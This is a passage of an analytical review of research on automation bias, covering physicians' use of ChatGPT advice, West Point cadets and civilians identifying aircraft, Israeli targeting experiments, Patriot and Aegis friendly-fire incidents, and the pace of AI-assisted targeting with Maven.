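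The evidence on how long the benefit lasted is weaker. Of the students who played up to 11 days before the case, 56.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who played 43 to 52 days before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups and took this as a sign that the effect persisted. But the late group contained only 57 students, and its nine-point advantage over the untrained students could be due to chance.

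Withdrawing was the only right answer, so the result could also reflect greater caution instead of better reasoning. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, although training still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for confidence. In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They seem to have made a weaker case for the tempting option without finding much more evidence against it, and verification requires finding such evidence. A second case in which racing was correct would have shown whether the students had become better at telling when to race and when to withdraw.

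In the study by Sellier and colleagues, the training carried over to a different kind of problem without a reminder, but most of the trained students still got the problem wrong. The test was also a classroom exercise, although the paper calls it a field setting.

### Changing the work instead of adding lessons

In their next trial, Qazi's team tested nudges instead of more teaching, and reported the results in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two doctors, all with AI training, each evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three. Half saw the advice alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers derived the rating and the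 light by averaging the outputs of three language models from different families.

The doctors with these additions scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Changing what doctors saw while they worked therefore improved on what the training had achieved. It is unknown whether further lessons would have helped as much, because no group received them. The gain is about half the size of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and compared different groups, so these results don't show that the signals halved the bias.

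The gain is also an average over all six cases, so some of it may have come from doctors accepting good advice more readily when the light was green. The doctors saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The test of the traffic light may have been unusually easy, because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice and the other three models had no particular reason to share them. In practice, three models that all draw on the same outdated record of a building might agree that it is a barracks, and the analyst would see a green light beside a wrong nomination. The light is also an automated aid itself, and an analyst could come to rely on it as uncritically as on the nomination.

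*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which richer interfaces changed how often people followed an AI's advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, and the AI had been right in more than two-thirds of those.

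## How West Point cadets compared with civilians

None of the trials of AI courses compared trained professionals with untrained ones, and none involved soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) comes closer. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that educates future US Army officers, with 702 civilians of similar age. The cadets, whose education includes AI, followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be part of the reason, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft in the test, which could account for much of the difference.

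### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

In May 2025, the director of a compulsory course in international relations invited 529 cadets to take the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course, and fewer than half completed it. The civilians had done the same tasks in 2022, in a nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. For the comparison, Kahn and colleagues kept only civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university.

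Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first practiced on five pictures with no time limit and were told after each one whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. They could still see enough to work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but in the harder ones one of the three features could be completely hidden, which sometimes made this impossible.

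After the participant's first answer, an AI system or a human analyst usually offered an identification, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human, whether it was described as extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and whether its advice was right. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, even when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

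Like the German dermatologists, the participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may have protected both groups from automation bias. Analysts usually see the software's identification first, so neither group's error rate is a good estimate of theirs.

### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds where the advice came from the AI. The last row of the table comes from a separate analysis that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

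| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted error rate when the AI was wrong (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3) |

The first two percentages probably understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because they seem to be based on all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice and 702 civilians about 1,560, which is close to the totals in the table. If the AI was wrong in half of these trials, the cadets followed its wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about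 18 per cent, much as in the adjusted analysis. These figures are the better ones to use, because they exclude trials in which nobody could have followed wrong advice.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a bigger problem. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following the AI only if they switched to its answer. Participants who had already answered correctly, and kept their answer when the AI agreed, therefore seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. If we again assume that half the advice was correct, both groups "rejected" it about 90 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe as a measure of distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

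The researchers had predicted that cadets would show less aversion to algorithms than civilians, and treat the nearly equal rates as evidence against that prediction. But if cadets' first answers were right more often, they had fewer to correct, so they could have been more willing than civilians to take good advice even though the rates were nearly equal.

Practice scores give a rough idea of how much this might matter. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of the practice rounds and civilians in 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier test rounds were just as accurate, the cadets would have started with about 199 right answers when the AI was wrong and given up 20 of them, or 10 per cent. The civilians would have started with about 414 and given up 143, or 35 per cent. When the AI was right, the cadets would have corrected about half of their wrong answers and the civilians about a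 fifth.

On these assumptions, the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad. But the assumptions are generous, since the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing hid the aircraft. If only 60 per cent of the cadets' first answers in the test were right, they would have corrected about 28 per cent of their wrong answers, not much more than the civilians did. The accuracy of first answers in the test rounds would settle this, but the published tables give accuracy only for the practice rounds.

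### Skill at the task

The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, and guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent, so most of them could hardly do the task. Their scores varied only slightly more than guessing would produce, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points against an expected 22. Perhaps they found the aircraft difficult, or many didn't try very hard at an online survey. The cadets expected to become officers and had more reason to care about telling friend from enemy.

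A civilian who is guessing loses little by taking someone else's answer. This may not be automation bias, since the civilian could not have used the evidence anyway. Clinicians who were better at a task also tended to be hurt less by wrong advice. The West Point result may reflect the same pattern and have little to do with what the cadets knew about AI.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained. But those scores were based on only five pictures, too few to measure anyone's ability well. A person who is right 77 per cent of the time in the long run will score three or fewer out of five about a third of the time. So adjusting for the practice score removes only part of the difference in skill.

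Practice scores also did not predict errors within the analysis, but skill may still matter, because it has two opposite effects on this measure that could cancel out. The researchers counted an error when wrong advice led someone to abandon a right answer. Skilled people are harder to talk out of a right answer, but they also start with more right answers, which gives them more chances to make this error.

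### What the study can say about training

Kahn and colleagues give a reasonable account of why West Point's teaching might help. All cadets learn the basics of working with AI and study how to make decisions with serious consequences. The academy's annual theme in 2024–25 was humans and machines on the battlefield. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on a short test of AI knowledge. Kahn and colleagues conclude that this education and exposure to AI appear to make appropriate use more likely, but add that "we cannot definitively prove that within the confines of this paper".

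That caveat is warranted because cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They chose a military career, and the academy selected them. The groups also differed despite being matched by age and university education. Of the cadets, 72 per cent were men and 59 per cent had a background in science or engineering, compared with 43 and 36 per cent of the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries. The analysis adjusts for sex, but it can't adjust for motivation or for whatever makes someone apply to a military academy.

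The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, since recognising an aircraft from its wings and tail does not depend on current technology, and the average person still knows little about AI. They accept, though, that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must reflect the spread of AI tools since 2022. By 2025, an ordinary student could have had two years' experience of chatbots giving false answers. If that made young people more careful, civilians surveyed in the same month as the cadets might have done better than the civilians in the earlier survey.

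The adjusted analysis found no sign that participants with a stronger AI background made fewer errors, so it offers no evidence that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. General trust in AI did not predict errors either, and on average the cadets trusted AI very slightly more than the civilians did.

This doesn't rule out a benefit from teaching. The knowledge questions were about definitions, such as whether machine learning is a type of AI, and a person can answer those without knowing how a classifier fails. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey also suggested that people with a little knowledge of AI may be more overconfident than those with none, and a test for a steady rise or fall could miss that pattern. Still, the study's only direct measure of AI background doesn't support the idea that AI background explains the difference.

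If the cadets had learned something specific about AI, they should have differed more from civilians when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, compared with 12.1 and 11.1 per cent for civilians. Cadets therefore changed their answers about 55 per cent as often as civilians with either kind of advice. The paper's descriptive tables give overall rates about twice as high, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians. The reason is unclear, but the ratio between the groups is similar. All these rates combine right and wrong advice and include the harder rounds, so they are not error rates. Still, the pattern seems to reflect cadets' greater confidence in their own answers more than a special wariness of machines.

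Kahn and colleagues put more weight on how cadets responded to the description of the adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still undergoing testing. Among the civilians, the description made almost no difference. They present this as evidence that cadets match their confidence to a system's proven performance, which is what West Point tries to teach.

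Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets were persuaded more often by an adviser that was still wrong half the time. A targeting unit could face the same problem if software that passed its tests is then used on a kind of vehicle the tests left out. The cadets' habit would help them choose which system to trust, but not notice which of its nominations was wrong.

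The cadets' scepticism about AI was mixed with enthusiasm. They were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Civilians tended to agree that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while cadets tended slightly to disagree. This is a good combination of views for a future officer, but in other studies such answers have predicted behaviour poorly.

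The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the paper by treating the effect of training as established. Horowitz was more careful, telling the magazine that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A stronger study would test cadets before and after they are taught about AI, or teach a random half of a class first and test everyone before teaching the other half.

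Even that study would need a different task to cover omission errors. When no advice arrived, participants gave their first answer and moved on, so the researchers could not observe whether anyone missed a problem because the AI had not flagged it. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, far too short to observe the gradual decline in checking that worries psychologists.

### Aids for telling friend from enemy

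Military researchers studied imperfect identification aids long before today's AI. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports a 2001 experiment in which 91 college students viewed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Over-reliance on the aid was more common than under-use (27 per cent against 13 per cent) at every level of reliability.

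*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), the same group's report for the US Army, treats over-reliance and under-use as two problems that any account of automation has to explain. The slide experiment is historically useful because it measured both, but its participants were students with no military training, so it could not test the effect of that training. It also doesn't really conflict with the West Point result, since the high rate of rejected advice there is probably an artefact of how rejections were counted.

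Kahn and colleagues slightly overstate the novelty of their results when they describe them as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve military police soldiers took part in live-fire scenarios designed to study how an identification aid's reliability affects the decision to shoot. About eight months before the West Point survey, Australian researchers finished testing future officers with labels that imitated those of an AI system.

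Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues reported the Australian trial in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They showed 81 trainee officers twelve video clips of about 20 seconds each. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. A stranger appeared, carrying a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainee could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips labelled the objects correctly, some labelled them wrongly and some had no labels.

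The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the right decision. The task was hard enough for correct labels to have helped. In the first set of clips, trainees did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the researchers' model is an ordinary logistic regression, its estimates for the clearer footage imply right decisions in about 93 per cent of the rifle clips and only about 29 per cent of the camera clips. Trainees apparently often decided to shoot people who were holding cameras, and correct labels did little to prevent this.

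Dobos and colleagues suggest that some trainees may have ignored the labels altogether because they had been told the labels could be wrong. The trainees may also have preferred to trust their own eyes. The warning alone does not seem to fully explain the result, because the Berlin students had heard a similar one and many still believed the aid. But the Berlin students had to open the evidence themselves, while the Australian trainees had it in front of them. An analyst who works from a summary is more like the Berlin students in this respect.

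The estimates are uncertain enough that the labels could have had a moderate effect in either direction. If taken at face value, the result suggests that the trainees were indifferent to the labels, not that they could tell correct labels from incorrect ones. The study did not include civilians or untrained recruits, so it can't show whether military training caused this indifference.

### Israeli personnel and a replica of a real system

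*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, is the largest recent study with military participants. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a detailed replica of a military targeting AI system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

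Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, summarises the work in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes. He also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

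His criticism is fair, since the assumption is much more common than the evidence for it. But preferring human intelligence to software is different from checking the evidence. An officer could approve most of the software's proposals without looking at the evidence, approve even more of the human ones the same way, and appear averse to algorithms. If officers approved ten fewer strikes in every hundred when the software proposed them, the comparison would show aversion even if all ten were sound. To find out whether officers could catch wrong nominations, the researchers would have to include some known to be wrong and compare how often officers approved those and the correct ones.

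The same problem applies to the extra information. According to the abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation and reduced aversion. But if participants became more willing to approve both right and wrong proposals, they would make more commission errors.

The Israeli participants distinguished between human and AI sources, whereas the West Point cadets hardly did. The stakes may explain this, since the Israelis were deciding whether to approve strikes that could kill civilians and the cadets were only labelling aircraft. Nationality, experience of war and the realism of the replica also differed, so the contrast is only weak evidence for this explanation.

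Shereshevsky describes the participants only as military personnel, who may include people who have never worked in targeting. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given serving targeting analysts a mix of correct and incorrect machine nominations and measured how well they told the two apart. The nearest evidence comes from these personnel and from cadets who have not yet been commissioned.

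## How Patriot and Aegis crews were trained, and what went wrong

Since the 1980s, air defence crews have worked with software that identifies targets, and official investigators have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes. The US Army's Patriot system and the US Navy's Aegis system both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptor missiles to those that seem to be threats. A Patriot operator who accepts the label "missile" for a friendly jet makes a commission error, just as an analyst does by approving a wrong nomination, but the operator has far less time to decide.

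### What the software decides and what the crew decides

A track is an object that the radar follows. Crews or the software identify it by its position, speed and electronic emissions, and by Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how much of the work Patriot and Aegis can each take over. On Aegis, a "doctrine" is a rule that the crew can switch on in the software.

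| Patriot setting | Nearest Aegis setting | What the software does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Follows the track | Decides what it is |
| Automatic identification | IFF and identification doctrines | Labels the track | Can override the label |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Picks out threats | Must order the shot |
| Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Fires at threats that meet set criteria | Can stop the shot |

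John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot's automatic engagement setting came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war, but Patriot crews work at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 and told crews not to use the automatic setting. Crews did use it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step. By 2002, the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

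### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

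The crew did make a check, but Patriot's software already treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the query mostly repeated one of the machine's own tests. A missing reply was also weak evidence that a target was hostile. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. If only one friendly flight in a hundred failed to answer, the 41,000 coalition sorties would have included about 410 silent ones, compared with the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot crews engaged in the same period.

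The crew lacked access to better evidence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. They also hadn't loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though these would have helped only if the Tornado's fault had left that mode working. According to an analysis on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was one of a pair and the other aircraft's IFF worked. A crew who knew this would have been more likely to override the label.

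The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. It judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time as less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The difference matters because the crew might have radioed the neighbouring battery in a minute, but in 10 seconds they could do little except accept or reject what the screen showed.

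The crew had completed their training. According to the inquiry, the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on generic threats instead of on recognising false alarms. The inquiry counted firing doctrine and training together as one of eight contributory factors. Another factor was that the system's criteria for identifying missiles were so broad that an aircraft making an ordinary descent could meet them. Tighter criteria might have saved the Tornado even with the same crew.

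*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. If that is right, following the rules more strictly would not have prevented the mistake.

### The order that brought down an F/A-18

Eleven days later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the command centre ordered the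 launch of two missiles. The batteries' agreement must have seemed like good confirmation, even though both were using Patriot and could have shared its weaknesses.

Hawley gives a different account, in which commanders wanted a second look before any shot after the loss of the Tornado, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the software on automatic. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the software was on automatic, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

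The two accounts disagree about whether the officer meant to fire. If he did, several people had accepted a wrong label and strengthened each other's belief in it. If Hawley is right, the officer was trying to keep control of the weapon and either didn't know or had forgotten how it would behave. He needed practice with that combination of settings, which commanders had introduced less than two weeks before. A general warning about trusting software would not have helped him much.

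### Drilled in routines

In 2004 the general commanding the Army's air defence centre asked the Army Research Laboratory how the two shootings had happened. Hawley answered that the operators had largely done what the Army had taught them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers had not fully fixed the problem, and Hawley found that the crews' training and tactics did not cover it, so crews could still believe that the software would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

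The Army taught crews to fight air battles much as it taught them to set up their equipment, as a routine to master. An Army board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised the emphasis on "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". The board also thought Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Units assessed crews on the same drills, so those who passed had good reason to think they were ready. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

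More time on the job might not have given crews the kind of exposure to failures that the Berlin students had. Two friendly aircraft were shot down in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Misclassifications that ended without a shot were probably more common, and Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, but an operator could still serve for years without knowingly seeing one. The Army would have had to stage failures for crews to get that exposure.

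Hawley has a stake in this account because he had warned the Army about the automatic setting in a 1992 paper. He reports that a member of the investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The board's reports that he quotes are classified, so outsiders can't check the context. But the British inquiry also criticised the training, and the Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. These findings support him, although the British and American investigators shared information, so they were not fully independent. None of these sources compared crews who had trained differently, so there is no estimate of how many mistakes better training would have prevented.

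Hawley doubts that training is enough. The general who asked for the review had described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By 2017, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are bad at staying alert while nothing happens.

### What the Army changed

After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and added more oversight of decisions to fire. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught trainees to query the system for evidence for or against its labels. The Army also tried out a larger coordination centre at battalion level, similar to the one on an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage an engagement.

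The early results were poor. The unit in a 2006 test of the new software and command arrangements completed its training events beforehand but did not meet its performance objectives. Hawley reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent during the test. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events went off script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. Exposing people to failures had similarly narrow effects in the Berlin experiments. Training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

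The combat record from Iraq can't show whether the reforms worked. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and no Patriot unit fired again during that phase of the war.

### Aegis and Iran Air 655

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present the Navy as a contrast. Its doctrine favours decisions by people. Several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify a track in an Aegis engagement, and they can do so by hand even when the software is set to automatic. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that IFF equipment might malfunction and advised them to have other aircraft look at a contact that did not reply.

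The Navy's manual also weakens the contrast with Patriot. The Navy told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it still had not replied correctly. The Patriot crew made much the same assumption about the Tornado. The Navy wanted sailors to train "until actions become almost second nature", which sounds closer to drilling than to judgement.

In July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, and intelligence reports had suggested an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. But the crew reported a descending military aircraft, and the ship fired.

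Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the shooting as a case of bias against automation, and conclude that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misjudge its output. The crew had correct information and did not use it. But it is less clear that they distrusted Aegis, since the researchers write only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. People who expect an attack may misread a rising altitude as a falling one without doubting the display, much as some pilots in simulators remembered warning signs that had not been there.

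The Navy issued the manual three years after the shooting, so it may describe how the Navy had long trained its crews or reflect what the Navy learned from the Vincennes. The manual therefore can't establish how sceptical that crew's training had made them.

Even so, the Vincennes case shows that teaching crews to doubt the software is not enough. Making the crew readier to reject its output could not have saved Flight 655, because the output was correct. The Patriot crews did need to reject a wrong label, so to help both, training would have had to make crews better at telling correct output from incorrect.

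### How far the comparison holds

The Army and Navy have clearly used similar automation in different ways, but it is much harder to show that the difference in training caused the difference in errors. In 2003 the Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, which leave little time for human judgement. They worked in small crews, sometimes with poor communications, with an enormous number of friendly flights overhead. The Vincennes had a much larger team, but it was in the middle of a sea battle. The cases are also 15 years apart.

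Counting accidents doesn't help either, because to compare error rates we would need to know how many friendly and civilian aircraft each kind of crew encountered, and the CSET report has no such figure for Aegis. *Machine Failing* (2024) offers another explanation, tracing both the Vincennes and Patriot shootings partly to flaws in how the military acquires systems and develops software. On that view, some of the burden on the crews came from faults that developers could have fixed earlier.

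A recent accident also makes the Navy's practice look less distinctive. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier over the Red Sea, and fired at a second. The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over without knowing the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have shown they were friendly.

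The Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the accident (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*). Officials judged the accident preventable, although the carrier group was under constant threat from Houthi missiles and drones (The Aviationist, 2025, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*). Either the Navy's preference for human judgement did not protect this crew, or their rushed training had not taught them to use their own judgement. The investigation's criticism of the training makes the second explanation plausible, and if it is right, a service's written doctrine is a poor guide to what its crews have learned.

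### What reaches the person at the screen

Both services failed to tell their operators what they needed to know about the equipment. Experience and a sceptical temperament are of limited use to an operator who has not heard about a fault. Army testers had seen Patriot misclassify tracks, but crews went to war without learning about it. On the Gettysburg, the new shift did not know about the IFF fault.

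An organisation also determines what its people practise. An operator who works mostly in automatic mode seldom identifies tracks by hand, and so gets little of the practice needed to overrule the software with confidence. The Army took Patriot's apparent success in 1991 as a reason to trust it, then taught new crews that trusting it was part of doing the job well. An operator who doubted the system in 2003 would have had to go against the drills, the default setting and probably the commander.

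Targeting analysts depend on their units in the same way. If one shift discovers that a classifier mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks but tells only the contractor, the next shift will have to discover the error itself, possibly after a strike.

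## Whether trained scepticism survives operational conditions

An analyst who has practised on staged failures and knows the classifier's faults still has to use that knowledge in a war. The Berlin students had easy checks and prompt feedback. Analysts in a large air campaign have less time for each case, work for commanders who want targets, and may never learn which of their decisions were wrong.

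### How fast the work goes

Officials and anonymous witnesses both say that software has made targeting much faster. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or days "into seconds". He also said that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a later CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, and reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

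Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays what officials told Bloomberg anonymously. In earlier wars, they said, staff could take hours to prepare target lists and check that each target fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, staff did much of that work in minutes with Maven.

None of these figures shows how long an analyst spent on one nomination. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many analysts work at once, and they may have developed some of the targets long before. Fifty analysts each working 12 hours that day would have had 36 minutes per target, and ten would have had about 7 minutes.

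Exercises suggest that a small staff could have little time for each targeting decision. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders then hoped that units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 made all of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The comparison concerns efficiency in exercises and does not show how many wrong nominations either cell accepted.

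The best-known figure for review time, about 20 seconds, comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers relied heavily on Lavender, a system that marked people as possible targets, and took about that long to approve its recommendations. The Cove's summary of the reply says the Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The military said its systems help human analysts and do not replace them, and called the report's figures "baseless in fact". Its denial came without records, so it doesn't refute the officers, but six accounts are not enough to establish how the whole army worked.

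The article on The Cove rightly argues that an army needs a clear procedure whether the review lasts 20 seconds or 200, but the length of the review matters for training. An analyst could open an image and look for civilian markings in 200 seconds, but would barely have time to read the summary in 20.

### What more minutes would buy

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that hurried people rely more on software when they decide whether two photographs show the same person. The paper also cites earlier research in which professional facial examiners, like novices, did worse with 2 seconds per comparison than with 30.

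By contrast, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no sign that people depended more on an aid under time pressure. That aid was right only 85 per cent of the time, and participants were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to rely on it. The researchers add that earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the aid. An analyst with a blurred image and two minutes left may have just as little choice.

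An invented example can help compare the value of better training with that of more time. A team has 1,000 analyst-minutes to review 100 nominations, 10 of which are wrong. A full check takes 28 minutes and catches 90 per cent of errors, while a glance takes 3 minutes and catches 30 per cent. Glancing at every nomination would take 300 minutes. Replacing a glance with a full check takes another 25 minutes, so the remaining 700 minutes are enough for 28 full checks.

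Assume that the errors are spread at random through the list. On average, 2.8 of them will be among the 28 nominations that get a full check, and 7.2 among the other 72:

errors caught = (2.8 × 0.9) + (7.2 × 0.3) = 2.52 + 2.16 ≈ 4.7

| Change | Full checks | Errors caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 4.7 |
| Full checks catch every error | 28 | 5.0 |
| Glances catch 40% of errors | 28 | 5.4 |
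| Twice as much time | 68 | 7.1 |
| A full check takes 10 minutes | 100 | 9.0 |

Training that made full checks perfect would catch only 0.3 more errors, because the team has time for so few of them. Improving the glances would help more, since most nominations get only a glance. Doubling the team's time would help far more than either.

The last row is the best case for software like Maven. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathers the data, a full check could take much less time and be just as thorough. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but its evidence is mostly about productivity.

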